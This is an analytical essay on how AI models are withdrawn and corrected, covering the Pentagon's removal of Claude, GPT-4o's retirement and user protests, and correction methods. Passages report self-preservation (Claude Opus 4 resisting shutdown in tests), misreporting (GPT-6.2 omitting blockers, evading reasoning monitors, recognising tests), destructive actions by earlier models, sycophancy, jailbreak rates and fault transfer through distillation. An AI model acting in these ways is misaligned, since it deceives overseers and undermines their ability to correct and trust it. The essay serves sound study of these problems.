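The memo called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk in all Pentagon systems while the military was using Claude to sift intelligence reports in its war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Claude had been dangerously faulty, commanders would have had to choose between continuing to use it and suddenly losing capacity in the middle of a war. Anthropic says it cannot reach its models on classified networks, so it could not have made that choice for them.

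A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. But any replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and Lauren Kahn said that even Microsoft Office takes months to install at the Pentagon. Officers also had to redo the routines they had built around Claude, which took the most work for those with the most elaborate ones.

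The order reached contractors slowly. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced it through a series of memos. The Pentagon's chief information officer reissued the instruction on 2 April and restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180. Some contractors had heard earlier, and at least one company, the arms maker General Atomics, had passed the instruction to its own suppliers in April, in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026).

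Contractors then had to find out whether they used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that its scheduling tool sends text to Anthropic. The laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to report every use of Claude and another month to remove it.

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September and that he expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to identify targets, had moved months earlier. The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was not a neutral judge of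 its product.

Ninety per cent in 195 days is probably slower than the Pentagon could manage in an emergency. The deadline allowed about that long, and people tend to use the time they have. The Pentagon also had a reason to go slowly, because a court might have made it put everything back. On 27 August, the day the original six months ran out, a judge in California ruled that the supply-chain-risk label was unlawful (news reports quoted in CDR Salamander, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, 2026). Less than a month later, an appeals court upheld the ban on Anthropic in military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

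Even so, an emergency order would have passed through the same layers of command and reached contractors who did not know what their software ran on. After the same announcement, the State Department switched models quickly and the Pentagon switched slowly. Much of the difference came from whether another model was already approved and connected.

### Models stored on devices

A talking toy can send a child's questions to a hosted model or answer them with a small model stored inside the toy. This choice largely determines how fast a fix can arrive. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG reported that a teddy bear called Kumma would tell children where to find matches and would talk about sex. The bear relied on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was able to suspend the manufacturer's access without locating any of the bears.

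If a model's weights are stored on devices, each device has to receive the correction. The model's developer sends a new version to the manufacturer, which adapts it to the device's chip, tests it and releases an update. The device then has to be switched on and connected, with enough free storage, and its owner may have to agree. Phones usually install the update within weeks. A car may sit in a garage without a connection for months, and a cheap toy may have no way of receiving updates.

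The manufacturer still has more control than a developer that has published its model's weights. It decides what its devices install, often knows how many have installed an update, and can sometimes turn off a feature remotely. But this control weakens as devices age. Suppose 85% of owners install a fix within a year, and the rest never do because their devices are too old for updates or never go online. If the fix prevents 99% of faults and people use old and new devices equally, about 16% of the faults would still occur, nearly all of them on devices without the fix. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can send a fix.

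A manufacturer could make its devices stop using a model if they have not checked for updates in, say, 90 days. This would limit how long a dangerous version stays in use, and for a toy the possible loss of function seems acceptable. The rule would be a poor one for a model that helps a car spot pedestrians, because losing the model on a remote road could be more dangerous than most faults in it.

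Developers whose applications use a phone's built-in model do not choose when the model changes. For months after an update, some of their customers will have the old version and others the new one, so their prompts have to work on both.

### Fallbacks and rehearsals

The most direct remedy is to have a second model ready. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on only one, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. An older or weaker model is often good enough in an emergency, as StateChat's users found.

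The choice of fallback model depends on what might go wrong. An older model from the same company is convenient when one version has a fault, but useless if a government bans the company or its servers fail. A rival's model covers those cases but may share the fault, since many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models. Developers can't know whether a fallback will work in their application until they test it with the application's own prompts. Where approvals are slow, such as on a classified network or in a hospital, the fallback needs approval before the first model fails.

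Many programmers recommend a switching layer, software that passes an application's requests to whichever model the firm has selected. Changing models should then require changing only one setting, but the firm still has to notice that its current model is being retired. Kim found that a layer was already in place in only 3% of migrations. Of those, 70% came after the old model had been shut down, compared with 72% of migrations without a layer.

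Kim also concludes that a layer makes the eventual fix smaller, but the evidence for this is weaker. The median migration with an existing layer added 20 lines. Migrations in which programmers built a layer added 164, but that count includes the layer itself, and migrations with no layer at all added only 8. The raw figures therefore don't show that a layer reduces the work, though it still might, because firms that install layers may have more complicated software to begin with.

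Other measures are cheaper. Kim suggests that providers put retirement warnings in the model's responses, where software can detect them. Providers may now email the warning to a contractor who left years ago, and several programmers in the study learned of a retirement from an error message. Customers could also run an automatic check that compares the model names in their code with the providers' published retirement dates. Kim thinks this would have prevented most of the late migrations. The check would not help in an emergency recall, because there would be no published date to compare against.

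A rehearsal would help with both. The hospital could block its note-taking application from reaching the model for an hour on a quiet morning. It may find that the fallback takes over, that the application saves empty notes without any warning, or that the billing department was using the same model without telling anyone. Before GitHub stopped accepting passwords from programs in 2020, it refused them for a few hours on dates it had announced, so that owners of forgotten software would notice in time to fix it. A model provider could likewise briefly block access to an old model a month before retiring it.

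Rehearsals annoy customers and cost money, and testing a second model that may never be needed also costs money. The owner of a dog-breed application can reasonably skip both and accept a few days offline, but a hospital should do both. It should also practise working for an hour without any model, with doctors writing their own notes, because a fault that affects every available model would leave it with nothing to switch to.

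## Users and customers who resist withdrawal

A business that loses a model usually just wants a replacement that works. Other people want the old model back, even if the new one is more capable, because they have come to think of the old one as a friend. If enough of them complain, the provider may change its mind, as Replika did in 2023 and OpenAI did in 2025.

### Replika in 2023

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion, and about half of its users treated theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, so companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

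De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts from that January and February in Replika communities on Reddit. Positive and negative posts were about equally common before the change, but afterwards there were about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The share of posts mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%, and the share mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the increase. The researchers used software to sort the posts, however, and when they read 100 that it had classed as sad, only 65 explicitly mentioned sadness.

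Seven weeks after the removal, Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion. New users got only the restricted version. This split was defensible if the age checks worked, since the regulator was mainly worried about children. But it would be a poor way to correct a fault such as encouraging emotional dependence, because the users already affected would keep the faulty version.

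The researchers also asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Among those told that their companion had turned cold, the average mourning score was 51 if they could not go back to the old version and 39 if they could. Imagined grief may differ from real grief, but the result suggests that people find a change easier to accept when they can undo it.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

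OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that there was no transition period. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch presentation.

Users protested within hours, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Some of the early anger was due to a technical fault. Altman said the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of the first day, which made it seem much less intelligent.

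On 8 August, Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would consider how many did so when deciding how long to offer it. By 12 August, the model was again available by default to all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Many of the people who had objected to withdrawal also objected to this milder correction.

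### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories.

Users' rights came up in 28% of posts with complaints about losing the choice of model, compared with 15% of other posts. Expressions of grief were not clearly more common in the posts with these complaints. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private disappointment into a campaign. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between words in posts from only 381 accounts.

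Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them into categories. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
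| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The percentages are approximate. In a check of 200 posts, a human reader and a panel of AI models agreed only moderately about the reasons, and Wu has not finished checking the other categories. Neither study shows what most users thought, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o.

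The distress seems common when companies change AI companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) lists 30 such changes on 19 platforms, half of them made for safety or regulatory reasons. In one, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and strong legal pressure. The ban was meant to protect teenagers, but losing access greatly distressed some of them.

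For 19 of the changes, the researchers compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the two weeks after, about 7.1 million posts and comments. They used unrelated communities to account for wider trends. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, though the second estimate is also consistent with no change. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11% rise in the odds would bring that to about 1.1%, which is a small increase but a serious one if it reflects real danger.

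Software classified these posts too, and it cannot diagnose anyone. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change in their list only if users had visibly reacted badly, so the results describe unpopular changes rather than updates in general.

### Why a provider might keep a faulty model

A provider may keep a faulty model to avoid distressing users, losing revenue, or losing customers to a rival. The evidence is strongest for distress. OpenAI (2026) explained that it restored GPT-4o after some subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The research suggests that the distress was real, although a company would rather give this reason than admit to worrying about money.

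Revenue probably mattered as well. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to customers leaving, although it is unclear how many left. OpenAI brought the model back only for paying users, although free users could have been just as attached to it. One innocent explanation is that subscriptions cover the cost of running an extra model. At Replika, the restored feature was part of a paid subscription, and hundreds of posts had mentioned refunds.

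Revenue can also be a reason to retire a model. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. A provider may therefore want to keep an old model while many subscribers use it and drop it once few do, whether or not it is faulty.

The evidence is weakest that providers fear losing users to a rival. Lai found few posts about moving to another company, and only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives. One user, who called their companion Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and Google could not win that user over with a better model. Business customers also tend to stay with their provider. Only 8% of the application migrations in Kim's study went to a different one.

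A study of #keep4o posts would miss people who quietly left for Gemini or Claude. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Executives may also act on a fear of losing customers even if few would leave.

### When people love the fault

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, called GPT-4o "overly agreeable" and reported that users were in revolt partly because its replacement seemed cold. Its agreeableness and the warmth users missed were much the same behaviour. If someone tells a chatbot that their family is against them, an answer that takes their side may feel kind even when it is bad advice.

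The people most affected by a model's flattery may be the ones who defend the model hardest, whereas nobody wants to keep a bad brake. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

That worry is reasonable, but it could easily become an excuse to ignore every complaint. Many protesters wanted GPT-4o for their work or objected to how OpenAI had treated them. Some may have loved it because it helped them. Do and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and others in which heavy users became lonelier. A provider therefore needs evidence of harm that doesn't depend on how much users like the model or how loudly they protest.

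Acting early also helps. When OpenAI rolled back the flattering update of April 2025, people had been using it for only a few days. By August, they had been using some version of GPT-4o for 15 months.

Waiting for people to switch models on their own can leave the harm in place, because the users who are harmed may also be the most attached. Suppose a model has 10,000 users and its flattery harms the 100 who are most attached to it. If the other 9,900 switch to a newer model, use falls by 99% with no reduction in harm. In the formula for remaining exposure, the old model would have a tiny share of use and nearly all of the fault.

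### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more personality and let users adjust how warm the responses were, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

The 0.1% probably understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it. If the figure counts all ChatGPT users, it includes those on free accounts, who had lost access to GPT-4o the previous August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

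The protest was larger this time, with #keep4o posts reaching their highest level in Wu's study around the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead. This is good evidence that users' resistance can delay a withdrawal without preventing it. Protesters won about six more months of access for subscribers, and by then OpenAI had better replacements and the withdrawal would upset fewer people.

Other customers kept GPT-4o for longer. Organisations could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still call it from their own software, but that access is due to end on 14 January, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

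| Who used GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | 7 August 2025 |
| Individual ChatGPT subscribers | 13 February 2026 |
| Organisations, in customised versions of ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

The withdrawal will have taken more than 17 months from first removal to last. Determined fans could in principle have kept using the model through the developer service, but not the version they knew. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's and left only older ones.

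The GPT-4o case is a limited guide to what would happen with a dangerous model. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, although it had earlier listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over that model. A company that had publicly called a model dangerous would find it harder to bring the model back. But six months would be a very long delay if the model were doing serious harm.

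Users continue to resist withdrawals. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December. Users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), saying that people rely on the mode for work, education and accessibility.

### What users can fairly expect

The protesters had a good case that the notice was too short. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but subscribers got 15 days. OpenAI gives developers six months' notice for its generally available models, which seems odd, since someone who talks to a model every night may find the change much harder than a programmer does.

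Notice may not be enough. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in the immediate reaction between changes that companies had properly explained in advance and those they had not. Practical help, such as letting people save their conversations or keep the old version for a while, seemed to matter more, but companies provided it in only 8 of the 30 cases. Where they didn't, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by about 49% more than where they did. An experiment they cite did find that a warning reduced people's sense of loss, so a provider should probably offer both notice and practical help.

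Users have a much stronger claim to advance notice than to keeping a model forever, because subscribers pay by the month and a company cannot run every old model indefinitely. If a model is encouraging people to harm themselves, even 15 days' notice may be too long. The provider could then restrict the dangerous conversations at once and let people save their chats and say goodbye under supervision. Some users would still object, as some did when OpenAI redirected emotional conversations, but their objections deserve less weight when the restriction prevents serious harm.

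Providers should also be clear about whether a decision is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while people who chose to end the relationship themselves felt more closure. In the Replika experiment, by contrast, being able to go back made the loss easier. Both findings make sense if a real option to return helps people but a vague hope of one does not. After August 2025, GPT-4o's users were partly in both situations, because they had the model back but didn't know how long they would keep it.

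### Keeping retired weights

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the weights and was running the model for developers. A company that deletes a model's weights cannot bring the model back. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, so it can reverse a mistaken withdrawal, and researchers can go back to a faulty model to study what went wrong.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying subscribers, and to developers on request, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It kept Opus 3 available partly because many users loved it, and does not promise to do the same for other models.

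Anthropic also softens retirements because models themselves may resist them. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved to avoid shutdown when the researchers left it no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to misbehave this way if retirement does not mean deletion. The tests were artificial, but keeping the weights as a precaution costs little compared with running the model.

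Keeping a retired model's weights also makes it easier for a provider to give in to a protest. The provider cannot truthfully tell users that the model is gone for good, and executives under pressure can bring back a faulty model as easily as a harmless one. A provider could therefore publish, before retiring a model for safety reasons, what would have to change for it to return.

Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to release the model, not just preserve it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI retired the model as outdated but considers it too valuable ever to release. Publishing the weights would let people keep their companion at no running cost to OpenAI. But OpenAI could then no longer redirect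 conversations with people in distress or withdraw the model again.

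## Whether a correction removes the fault

A developer may control every copy of a model and have users who accept any change, yet still lack a correction that works. In the formula for remaining exposure, f measures how well the correction works. The shallowest corrections change only the text that surrounds a conversation, and the deepest replaces every weight in the model. Deeper corrections usually cost more and take longer, but they don't always work better.

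### Changed instructions

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, which is the quickest kind of correction and takes the fewest resources. Someone writes a few sentences, tests them and adds them to every conversation. The only ongoing burden is that the model has slightly more text to process.

When a developer corrects a model by adding instructions to its prompt, the weights stay the same, so the model keeps its old tendency and the instructions have to counteract it every time. They may fail in a long conversation, or when the user pushes hard for the opposite behavior. They also affect only the products that include them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added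 instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. But a company that calls the same models from its own software writes its own prompt, so it benefits only if it adds similar instructions.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It scores how harmful each request or answer seems and blocks any that score above a threshold. The developer has to collect examples to train the classifier, then pay to run it on every request. Anthropic took less than three weeks to build and test the one it added to Claude Fable 5.

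The threshold is hard to choose because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

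Persistent attackers are another problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that people using specially written inputs to get round leading models' safeguards still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. Safeguards that stopped 93% of attempts would produce that success rate if the attempts were independent. If they stopped 99%, an attacker would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of success, which would give a provider more time to notice and close the account.

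A classifier can also hide a fault that is still in the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. The model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening when the classifiers were on, but an early version rarely refused when they were off. Ordinary customers would never have noticed this fault, but someone who stole the model's weights could have exploited it. SecureBio told OpenAI about the fault on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request with the classifiers off.

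### Further training

Further training changes the model's weights. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In another, developers attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. Either way, the developer has to gather good examples, run the training and then repeat its safety tests, because changing the weights can affect behaviour nobody meant to change. This can take days or weeks.

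The main weakness is that a model learns from examples and may not apply the lesson to cases that look different. Bengio and colleagues cite a project in which volunteers found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that developers had trained to resist them. Training can also affect behaviour it did not target. In an experiment they also cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. Correcting one behaviour could likewise change others unintentionally, for better or worse.

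### Removing specific knowledge

Sometimes the fault is information stored in the model, such as a private person's medical history or details of a dangerous technique. The developer can then try unlearning, which avoids retraining the whole model. Most methods train the model to do worse on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. This takes fairly little compute, but it can make the model unstable, and people can sometimes recover the information. Developers may also struggle to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

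Exact deletion has a stricter aim, which is to produce the very model that training would have produced without the unwanted examples. The difficulty comes from the way training works. In simplified form, each step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × g(w(t), B(t))

where

- w(t) is the set of weights before step t,
- B(t) is the batch of examples used in that step,
- g is the gradient, which describes how the model's error on the batch changes as each weight changes,
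- η(t) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Taking one example out of B(t) changes w(t+1). The next step starts from those weights, so its gradient changes too, and so does every later step. So nobody can find the part of the finished weights that came from one example and subtract it.

To remove the effect of a training example, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before training reached that example, and repeat the rest of the training without it. To get exactly the model that training without the example would have produced, the developer also needs to know the order of the examples, how they were grouped, the learning rate at each step and the random seeds. If any of these differ, training produces different weights. The developer must record these details during the original training, because it cannot work them out from the finished model.

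Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that keeps these records. When someone asks for a deletion, the system returns to a clean saved copy and repeats the training, replacing each deleted example with a blank one of zero weight. X tested this on a model with about 2.8 billion weights by deleting a random 5% of the examples. Every stored value matched that of a separate run that had also left those examples out. The method also produced exact matches on two smaller models.

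These were runs of additional training on a single processor, whereas leading developers train on thousands at once, where tiny differences in rounding are harder to control. The amount of training to repeat is a bigger obstacle. If m unwanted examples are scattered at random, the first one appears, on average, after 1/(m+1) of the training, and the developer has to repeat everything from that point. This saves half the work for one example, a tenth for nine, and about a quarter of 1% for 400.

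Exact deletion is much better suited to erasing one person's data on request than to correcting most faults. It removes particular training examples, but the model may keep an ability or a fact that it also learned from other documents. Often there is also no list of bad examples to delete. OpenAI, for example, traced GPT-4o's flattery to a combination of changes in training, not to particular documents.

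### Retraining from scratch

Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so a developer that finds serious problems in its original training data may have to retrain the model from scratch. For a leading model, this usually takes weeks or months on very expensive computers, and the developer then has to repeat all the later safety training and testing.

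A new set of weights may have the old fault if the developer trains the model on similar data. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites tests by Wessling in which 45% of code samples written by AI models failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. One likely reason is that models learn from public code in which human programmers made the same mistakes. In that case, retraining will help only if the developer also removes the bad code or teaches the model to avoid it.

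### Successors with different faults

Developers often leave a fault in place until the next model, which may fix it but introduce others. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but they also more often left out obstacles when they described their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

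In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a newsletter review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz describes further changes that OpenAI disclosed. Both models had become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI partly solved this by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Scores on most alignment tests stayed about level, which Mowshowitz considers a loss of ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

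GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar mix of improvements and setbacks a few months earlier. It was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data, and it was better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. But OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide for people checking its behaviour.

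Fewer destructive actions are a real improvement, and a customer who lets a model run unattended might reasonably accept somewhat worse reporting in return. But a model that leaves problems out of its reports makes its remaining faults harder to find, so the next correction may start later. Customers also can't combine the strengths of both models, since going back to GPT-6 Astra would bring better reports but more improper actions.

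### A patch for derivatives

Retraining every derivative on corrected weights is expensive. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested a shortcut in November 2026. Their method makes one small patch from an official model and adds it to any derivative in the same family (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026).

To make the patch, they gave the official model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and compared its internal activity on the two groups. The difference between the averages is a direction, v, that tends to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The patch then changes each selected block of weights, W, by

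ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the block's output that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main version, λ was 0.2 for the small models, which makes that part 20% stronger, and 0.4 for the large ones. The patch needs no training, and finding the directions for the small models took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. A derivative's owner can remove the patch as easily as add it.

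Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 20 derivatives from four families, using 15 public sets of test questions. They counted as a derivative one model that had never had safety training. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the patch. Higher is better in every column, so a higher score on harmless requests means fewer needless refusals.

| Family, by number of weights | Derivatives | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
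|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The small Llama derivatives had fallen 4.9 points below their official model on harmful requests, and the patch more than made up the loss. They had also lost 4.8 points on cyberattack requests, but the patch restored only 2.9. The patched models in all four families refused more harmless requests, and the largest models also lost some general ability.

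The gains look smaller when measured by f. Before the patch, the small Llama derivatives scored 50.9 on harmful requests, meaning they complied with about 49% of them. After the patch, they still complied with about 41%. The patch therefore prevented roughly 17% of the harmful answers in that family, and only about 4% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama family. That is a good result for two minutes of computing, but the developer of an official model could hardly call it a repair.

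Some derivatives also got worse, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower overall with the patch. For one of them, Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless prompts used to make the patch with ordinary instructions, which turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. Because the choice of prompts matters this much, an owner should test a patched model before relying on it. An earlier method called SafetyLock did worse on the same models, raising the score on harmful requests by 5.8 points but cutting the score on harmless ones by 13.8.

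The exact figures are uncertain because the three AI judges that marked the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. With a single judge, some of the safety gains would have become losses. Han and Takahashi did not test the patched models against attackers who adapt to the patch, and they warn that someone could reverse it to weaken a model's safeguards. The patch is most useful to a company that wants a safe model but cannot afford retraining.

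### Faults that pass to other models

A model can also pass on a fault to models that share none of its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. If the teacher flatters its users, many of the answers will contain flattery and the student will probably learn it. Both useful and dangerous abilities pass on in the same way.

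Research by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggests that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its fault even after a developer removes every answer that shows it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers that never mentioned cats. A student model trained only on these numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

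Cloud and colleagues found this "subliminal learning" reliably when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also with a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it with a small Gemma model. It did not occur when the teacher and student started from different base models, so a company that distils a competitor's model probably faces little risk from number sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Visible faults remain the more obvious danger, since a student can learn those from the answers themselves.

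Correcting the teacher does not correct students that already exist. A student has its own weights, trained on the teacher's past answers, and has no connection to the teacher afterwards. To correct the student, its developer would have to collect new answers from the corrected teacher and train the student again, possibly from an earlier copy. The developer might never learn that this is necessary, because a student need not appear among the teacher's declared derivatives. A developer that distilled a model without permission is very unlikely to have told the provider.

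A provider can at least limit what future student models learn from its model's answers. If a classifier blocks harmful answers, nobody can collect them for training. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. Neither step affects answers that someone has already saved.

### What the model has already produced

Suppose a hospital's note-taking application has spent three months adding diagnoses that the doctor never made. The provider corrects the model and new notes are accurate, but the false diagnoses are still in the patients' records, where another doctor may prescribe medicines because of them or an insurer may raise a premium. To repair the damage, the hospital has to find out which notes the faulty version wrote, have someone check them, and contact anyone who acted on them. If neither the hospital nor the application's maker recorded the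 model version for each note, staff may have to check all three months of notes by hand.

Code is easier to check because programs can search it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined AI-written code and found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 saved changes across 1,643 public projects. Not all of these are dangerous now, but some could become so when the surrounding code changes.

Estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure vary a lot. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable. The researchers built their tasks around the most dangerous known kinds of flaw, so ordinary work should produce fewer. A study of 7,703 public files, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files.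 That figure may be too low, because automatic scanners miss some flaws. In another experiment, participants who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not but were more likely to believe it was secure, so people also have little reason to go back and check their code.

#### A recurring security flaw

Suppose a hosted coding model writes website code that pastes whatever a visitor types into a database query. A malicious visitor can then type database code, and the website will run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a realistic example. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 AI-proposed changes to the security-related parts of programs and found that injection flaws were among the most frequent problems.

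The number of flawed programs still in use t months after the correction is roughly

N(t) = P × (1 − r) + n × (1 − f) × t

where

- P is the number of flawed programs in use when the provider corrects the model,
- r is the part of them that their owners repair,
- n is the number of flawed programs the model wrote each month before the correction,
- f is the part of the fault that the correction prevents.

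Suppose the model wrote 2,000 flawed programs a month for ten months, so P is 20,000. The provider then trains it to build queries safely, with an f of 0.95, and it now writes 100 flawed programs a month. The correction looks excellent to customers, but the 20,000 old programs are as vulnerable as before.

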